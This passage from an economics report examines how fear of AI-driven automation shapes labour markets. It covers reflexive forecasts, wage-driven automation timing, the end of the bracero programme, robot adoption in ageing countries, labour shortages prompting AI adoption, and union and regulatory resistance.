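That should have raised starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and the starting pay of young recruits, which supports neither explanation. Both could be true, with their effects on pay cancelling out, or employers may be slow to change their pay scales. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many exposed jobs. In the Census Bureau data, young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries, which is weak evidence that the cause lies with employers.

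Software developers are a partial exception. The pay of those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young developers' pay may have grown faster because fewer young people wanted the work, or because firms had mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. The second explanation seems more likely for programming, because American colleges were still producing record numbers of computer science graduates in 2025.

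Job applications would be better evidence than pay. If young people are avoiding jobs exposed to AI, employers should receive fewer applications per vacancy and take longer to fill each one, whereas if employers have cut back on hiring, they should receive more applications per vacancy. Recruitment websites and large employers have these figures, and researchers could compare them for the same entry-level job before and after 2022.

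Following graduates by subject would also help. For *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) are using government data to track employment, pay and time to first job for graduates of subjects more and less exposed to AI. People who finished an accounting degree had already chosen the field, so if they take longer to find work than earlier graduates did, a lack of interest in accounting is unlikely to be the reason.

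None of this would show whether employers were acting on a forecast or on what AI had already done. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can mislead, because a firm without AI may also stop hiring juniors if it expects to adopt it soon. Asking firms what they expect and then tracking their hiring would be better. The German survey that Rost and Stephany used is quarterly and already covers staff numbers, so by mid-2028 researchers could check whether the managers who expected to hire fewer beginners actually did.

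## Whether acting early speeds up or slows down AI's effect

When students avoid accounting and firms stop training juniors because of what they expect from AI, they change the job market that they were trying to predict. This feedback can make a forecast come true sooner, later or not at all. A shortage of people who want to be accountants gives firms more reason to automate the work, but firms may lack the staff to install the software if too few people study computing.

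### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) uses the title phrase for a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He describes a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he names the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true.

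Many forecasts about AI fit neither definition exactly. Driverless trucks might well arrive even if no driver had heard of them, so drivers' responses may affect when the trucks arrive more than whether they do.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a forecaster can publish a forecast, have people act on it and still be right. Suppose someone wants to predict what percentage of accounting firms will have automated their bookkeeping by 2035. If P is the published forecast and p is the result, then

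p = R(P)

where R describes how people respond. A correct public forecast is a value of P for which R(P) = P.

The accuracy of a forecast about automation doesn't show whether the forecast sped automation up, slowed it down or made no difference. Suppose 30 per cent of firms would automate if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to that share, perhaps because it scares trainees away. A forecast of 30 per cent then leads to 42 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent leads to 50. Now suppose 70 per cent would automate without a forecast, and each point in the forecast subtracts 0.4 points, perhaps because clerks organise against the software. A forecast of 50 per cent again comes true, this time by lowering the share from 70 per cent.

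Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists if the result must lie within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. As they pointed out in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), the theorem does not require that repeated published corrections settle on that forecast. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the result by 1.5 points, the corrections would swing further and further from the right figure, but a forecaster who knew R could still publish it at once.

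In practice nobody knows R for AI. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know every relationship in the market, including how far people will believe the forecast. The theorem also has limits. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

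Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true because people believe it. Someone who joins an unpopular occupation for its higher pay behaves like a hermit, which limits how much the occupation shrinks when others avoid it out of fear. A firm that automates because it expects its competitors to do so behaves like a tracker. The same forecast could therefore have a much stronger effect on employers than on workers.

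### How much a pay rise speeds up automation

Salman suggests that workers' fear of automation could make it happen sooner. If they avoid an occupation they consider risky, labour costs in it rise and firms have more reason to automate. Salman does not test whether trucking firms have responded this way.

The last step depends on a condition that the economist Joseph Zeira modelled in 1998. In the version used by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, a firm that has access to a suitable machine uses it for a task if

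W / A > P

Here W is a worker's pay, A is the worker's output divided by the machine's, and P is what the machine costs over the same period. If a clerk earns $50,000 a year and does twice as much work as one copy of a program, the firm automates the job once a copy costs less than $25,000 a year.

How much sooner a pay rise leads a firm to replace a worker with a machine depends on how fast the machine is getting cheaper. Suppose a machine can do exactly one worker's job and costs $200,000 a year today. The table shows how long the firm waits before buying it if the worker earns $50,000 a year, and how long it waits if a shortage of workers raises that pay by 10 per cent.

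| Yearly fall in the machine's cost | Wait at $50,000 | Wait at $55,000 | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 years | 3.6 years | 3 months |
| 15% | 8.5 years | 7.9 years | 7 months |
| 5% | 27.0 years | 25.2 years | 22 months |

The machine becomes cheaper than the worker ln(1.1) ÷ −ln(1 − f) years sooner than it otherwise would, where f is the yearly fall in the machine's cost. This holds whatever the machine's starting price. If the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, the difference is about three months.

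Salman found that more exposed truck drivers earned 2.6 per cent more. Even if that difference came entirely from higher hourly pay, it would bring driverless trucks forward by less than a month if the trucks' cost fell by 30 per cent a year, and by six months if their cost fell by 5 per cent a year.

Pay may matter even less for office work that AI can already do. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour spending with about three cents of AI spending. If the worker's pay rose by 10 per cent, the firm would be comparing three cents with $1.10 instead of $1. A firm that has not automated at those prices probably has some other reason, such as doubts about quality. The study warns that these firm-level results do not show that AI reduces total employment.

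However, automation costs more than the price of the AI system, because a firm also pays people to set it up, check its work and correct its mistakes. Those costs may fall much more slowly than the price of computing, so for some offices the bottom row of the table could be more realistic than the top one.

### What farmers did when they lost their workers

The end of the bracero programme shows how employers respond to a sudden shortage of workers. Under agreements with Mexico, the programme supplied American farms with almost half a million seasonal workers a year. The US government ended it on the last day of 1964, mainly to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

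Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. Their model implied that in a state where braceros had made up 30 per cent of the workforce, farm pay should rise by about 12 per cent if farmers changed nothing else, or by about 3 per cent if they could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. Pay actually rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and the number of Americans doing seasonal farm work there did not clearly increase.

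Many Californian tomato growers bought machines instead. Harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used them until the programme ended, when adoption rose sharply. There was no similar rise in Ohio, where tomato growers had not depended on braceros.

Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine. Production of five of the six such crops studied fell substantially in the affected states and stayed lower. The shortage of workers therefore sped up automation only where a usable machine was already on sale.

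The tomato harvest also shows that automation can speed up without a rise in pay. In the model used by Clemens and colleagues, some farms harvest by hand and others by machine. When workers leave, more farms switch to machines, and pay stays the same. If the same happens in offices, young people could be avoiding exposed jobs without creating an obsolescence rent. The American payroll data show no clear link between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay, which would be consistent with this but has other possible explanations.

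Most occupations will not lose workers as suddenly as these farms did. The law removed a large part of the farms' workforce within a few years, whereas students who avoid accounting reduce the number of accountants gradually. A harvester also did one well-defined job. Bookkeeping software that firms can already buy resembles the tomato harvester in some ways, but a trucking firm that runs short of drivers in 2026 is, for most long-haul routes, closer to the position of a lettuce grower.

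### Robots in ageing countries

Younger and middle-aged people do most manual factory work, so an ageing workforce creates a slower and more predictable shortage of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. Differences in ageing accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how fast countries adopted robots. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period.

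Robots might have changed where people live and work, which would affect the age of the workforce. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier and found a similar result. Current and future ageing predicted the use of robots, but past ageing did not. This suggests that firms may buy robots partly because they expect a shortage of workers. Demographic forecasts are unusually reliable, though, because everyone who will be 40 in 2040 has already been born.

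A shortage of workers can also affect which machines companies invent. Countries that were ageing faster patented and exported more automation technology, which then spread to other countries. A lack of factory workers in Japan or Germany could therefore speed up automation in a country that has plenty of them.

Ageing had no such effect on the use of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which help workers more than they replace them. So these results are more relevant to an AI system that closes a company's books on its own than to one that helps an accountant do it. Industrial robots are also expensive, at roughly $66,000 each in the trade data. If AI becomes cheaper much faster than robots did, shortages should have less influence on when firms adopt it.

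### Firms that adopt AI because they cannot hire

Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a shortage of workers makes firms more likely to adopt AI. In their sample of 2,973 German firms, about 4.2 per cent of those that struggled to fill vacancies in 2017 started using AI soon afterwards, compared with 2.1 per cent of those that had filled their vacancies as planned.

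After adjusting for size, research spending and other differences, the researchers estimated that a firm with no unfilled vacancies had about a 2.4 per cent chance of adopting AI, and that five unfilled vacancies added 2.2 percentage points. Growing firms might have both more vacancies and more interest in AI, but hiring five people added only 0.2 points, so growth alone does not seem to explain the link. The link also remained when the researchers used local conditions, such as how many people worked for bankrupt firms in the district, to predict which firms would have trouble hiring.

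Only 86 firms in the main sample had adopted AI, and they did so before chatbots became common, but later surveys covering AI use up to 2024 gave similar results. The link was strongest for firms looking for graduates, especially in computing, mathematics and engineering. Those firms may have used AI to do work they could not find staff for. Some may also have been trying to hire engineers because they already planned to use AI.

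American firms have responded similarly when they could afford to. Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, used a language model to find mentions of labour shortages in 119,004 calls between company managers and investors from 2005 to 2021. Companies that talked more about shortages later hired more AI staff, filed more AI patents and employed fewer people for each dollar of assets. Those that repeatedly reported shortages invested more in new production methods. Companies short of cash raised pay more than others did and invested less in labour-saving technology, so a shortage speeds up automation less where firms cannot easily borrow.

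Most of the shortages in these studies came from a change in the law, falling birth rates and strong demand for workers, not from fear of automation. The studies therefore support the second half of Salman's loop, in which a shortage of workers leads to automation. The first half, in which fear of automation causes the shortage, depends mainly on evidence about truck drivers and teamsters. The loop may barely have started in office work, since American colleges awarded a record number of computer science degrees in 2025.

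### More people who can build or use AI

Expecting AI to matter can also draw people into developing it. AI degrees have multiplied, and some students have left college to work in the field. More researchers would speed up progress if AI companies had money and computing power but too few capable staff. They would make little difference if computing power were the main limit. More people are studying AI, but we can't tell from enrolment figures whether they have made it better or cheaper. Some of those who changed their plans, including the two students who left MIT and Harvard for AI safety organisations, may want to slow AI development down.

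There is better evidence that training people to use AI increases its use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Where employers encouraged and invested in chatbots, more workers used them and found them more useful, and the gaps in use between demographic groups were smaller. Wider use did not bring large changes in the labour market at that stage.

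Many other workers might respond to the same encouragement. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports research by economists at the European Central Bank (ECB). About half of workers said that better training and a better understanding of AI's uses would encourage them to adopt it, and about half of firms planned to invest in AI training over the next 12 months. Firms may not carry out all these plans, since service firms around New York retrained fewer workers than they had expected to.

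Faster adoption of AI need not cause faster job losses. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4 per cent without reducing employment, and concluded that firms need to invest in training or in software and data to get the full benefit. So a clerk who learns to use AI out of fear may speed up its effect on output well before it affects the number of clerks. Employment could still fall later if the clerk's firm finds that it can do the same work with fewer people.

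### Too few people to put AI to work

If firms need skilled staff to adopt AI, a shortage of those staff should slow adoption. European surveys differ on how common such shortages are. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, reports that 70 per cent of European Union firms that had considered AI but did not use it cited a lack of expertise. Only 18 per cent said AI was not useful to them.

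But most firms without AI have never seriously considered it. The 70 per cent amounts to less than 8 per cent of all firms with at least ten employees. Euronews (2026) gives a similar figure of 10.5 per cent for firms with 50 to 249 employees, and lack of expertise was still the most common reason they gave. The ECB's survey in late 2025 included firms that had not looked into AI. ECB (2026) reports that 30 per cent of firms not using AI named lack of usefulness as the main barrier, while around 20 per cent reported problems such as incompatibility with their existing systems.

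These results are consistent if firms meet the obstacles one after another. A small builder may see no use for AI and never ask who would install it, while a manufacturer that has chosen a system may find that nobody on its staff can connect it to the stock records. Lack of expertise would therefore delay more firms as interest in AI grows. But it does not necessarily hold a country back. In Euronews' figures, firms in Denmark and Finland cited it more than most, yet both countries are usually among the leaders in AI adoption.

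Fear of AI could make this shortage worse. If some American students turned away from computing because they expected AI to write software, employers will have fewer graduates to install and maintain AI around 2030. But a shortage could also speed up adoption, since in the German results firms that lacked technical staff were more likely to adopt AI. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the installation AI can do itself. A firm that needs six engineers to introduce AI has to wait for them, but if AI reduces that number to one, a smaller graduating class would hardly matter.

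### Unions, rules and other resistance

People who fear for their jobs can also try to stop or delay automation. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about automation made American participants more supportive of unions, redistribution and public retraining, but most of these would help people cope with automation rather than slow it down.

Driverless trucks are a more direct example. California issued its first permits to test them about 15 months after Aurora began carrying freight without drivers in Texas, and the Teamsters union has sued to overturn the rules that allow such permits. State rules can therefore delay a technology locally by more than a year. But legislators and officials also worry about safety, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from concern about drivers' jobs.

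Long-haul drivers, whose work developers want to automate first, rarely belong to a union. Fewer than 10 per cent of all American drivers say they do, according to Salman, and membership is concentrated in parcel companies and firms that combine small loads.

Resistance can also speed up automation if it makes workers more expensive without restricting machines. Ending the bracero programme was supposed to protect American farm workers, but it led tomato growers to buy harvesters. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise report that countries with stronger union bargaining, more employment protection and higher labour taxes adopted more robots, presumably because labour cost more. A union that wins a 10 per cent pay rise gives employers a reason to automate sooner, while a rule requiring a driver in every truck removes most of the savings from automation for as long as it lasts.

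Legal uncertainty also seems to slow adoption. Of the European firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 54 per cent gave legal uncertainty as a reason, according to AI Council at BCCI. That uncertainty could be about privacy, copyright or liability, so at most part of it comes from people's fear of losing their jobs.

### Faster automation and greater harm

People can be better off for acting early even if this makes the machine arrive sooner. In the earlier example of a trade with 1,000 workers, 440 people are in the second half of their careers when the machine arrives, and pay falls to $23,000. If nobody had expected the machine, there would have been 500 people at that stage, and the same equations put their pay at $20,000. The 440 also earn $59,000 a year during the period of dread, compared with the $50,000 the 500 would have earned.

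The higher pay gives employers a reason to buy the machine sooner. By the same calculation as in the table, an 18 per cent pay rise brings the purchase forward by almost six months if the machine's cost falls by 30 per cent a year, and by a little over three years if it falls by 5 per cent. Even after losing those three years of high pay, a worker in the forewarned trade would earn roughly $120,000 more over a 40-year career than one in the trade that had no warning. Customers would pay for part of these extra earnings through higher prices.

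If the machine never arrives, the only effect is a shortage. The trade has 880 workers instead of 1,000 for as long as people believe the forecast, and customers pay more for less work. The farms that could not mechanise produced less, which suggests how this might look in practice. Hospitals that run out of radiologists cannot adapt as a farm can by switching crops, though in radiology the fixed number of training places kept the forecast from reducing the number of new doctors.

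Firms that stop training juniors could cause a shortage that takes much longer to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 1,000 people a year, each for a 40-year career, and then cuts its intake by a fifth for five years. It ends up with only 2.5 per cent fewer members. But ten years after the cut ends, it has a fifth fewer people with 10 to 15 years' experience than it otherwise would, and firms rely on that group for new partners and senior managers.

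By then, firms might use AI less because they have too few experts to check its work, or they might depend on it more because they have nobody else. Greater dependence seems plausible given the German firms that adopted AI when they could not find graduates. The European productivity results suggest that such firms would get less out of AI without trained staff. AI could therefore do more of the work while fewer people are able to notice its mistakes. Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs began to fall behind only in 2022, so it is too early to see whether a shortage of experts leads firms to use AI less or depend on it more.

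### One occupation or most of them

Much of this feedback would work differently if AI threatened most occupations instead of one.

| Response | AI threatens one occupation | AI threatens most occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Workers avoid threatened jobs | They move to safer jobs, and employers pay more or automate | Few jobs are safer, so workers have less reason to move |
| Workers learn to use AI | They may keep their jobs or move more easily | Short courses can still pay, but not for long |
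| Too few people can install AI | Adoption slows | AI may be able to install itself |
| Workers organise | Most other people gain from cheaper services | Far more people have a reason to support limits |
| Firms stop training juniors | One profession may run short of experts | The gap matters only where AI still needs people |

Fear of AI can speed up automation by driving workers out of an occupation, which leaves its employers short of labour. This effect weakens more than the others if AI threatens every occupation, because workers then have no reason to leave a particular one, and its employers face no special shortage.

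An AI threat shared across occupations could still create shortages in those that take many years to enter, because it makes long training less worthwhile. If fewer people were willing to spend a decade becoming surgeons, hospitals would have more reason to pay for surgical robots, even if nobody thought surgery was especially easy to automate.

Political resistance is likely to grow as more people feel threatened. Two million truck drivers have far fewer votes than the customers who would benefit from cheaper freight. If most workers expected to lose their pay, they could outvote the people who expected to gain. But they might vote to share the proceeds of automation instead of slowing it, as the Americans in Golin and Rauh's experiment seemed to prefer.

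### How strong the evidence is

The strongest evidence is that worker shortages lead to automation when a suitable machine is already on sale. This evidence comes from American farms, factories across 60 countries, and company data from Germany and the United States. The evidence that fear of automation creates such shortages is weaker and comes mostly from a few driving occupations.

Danish and other European data suggest that training increases the use of AI, although employers who offer training may differ from others in ways that also increase AI use. The evidence that a lack of skills slows adoption comes mostly from the reasons firms give in surveys, and the German results partly contradict it.

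Evidence that fear leads to effective resistance comes from only a few cases, such as driverless trucks in California, where people also had other motives. The two claims with the weakest support are that newcomers to AI work are speeding up its progress and that firms which train fewer juniors now will run short of experts later. Both are plausible, but nobody has yet measured either effect. Counts of mid-career accountants, lawyers and programmers in the 2030s would help test the claim about experts.
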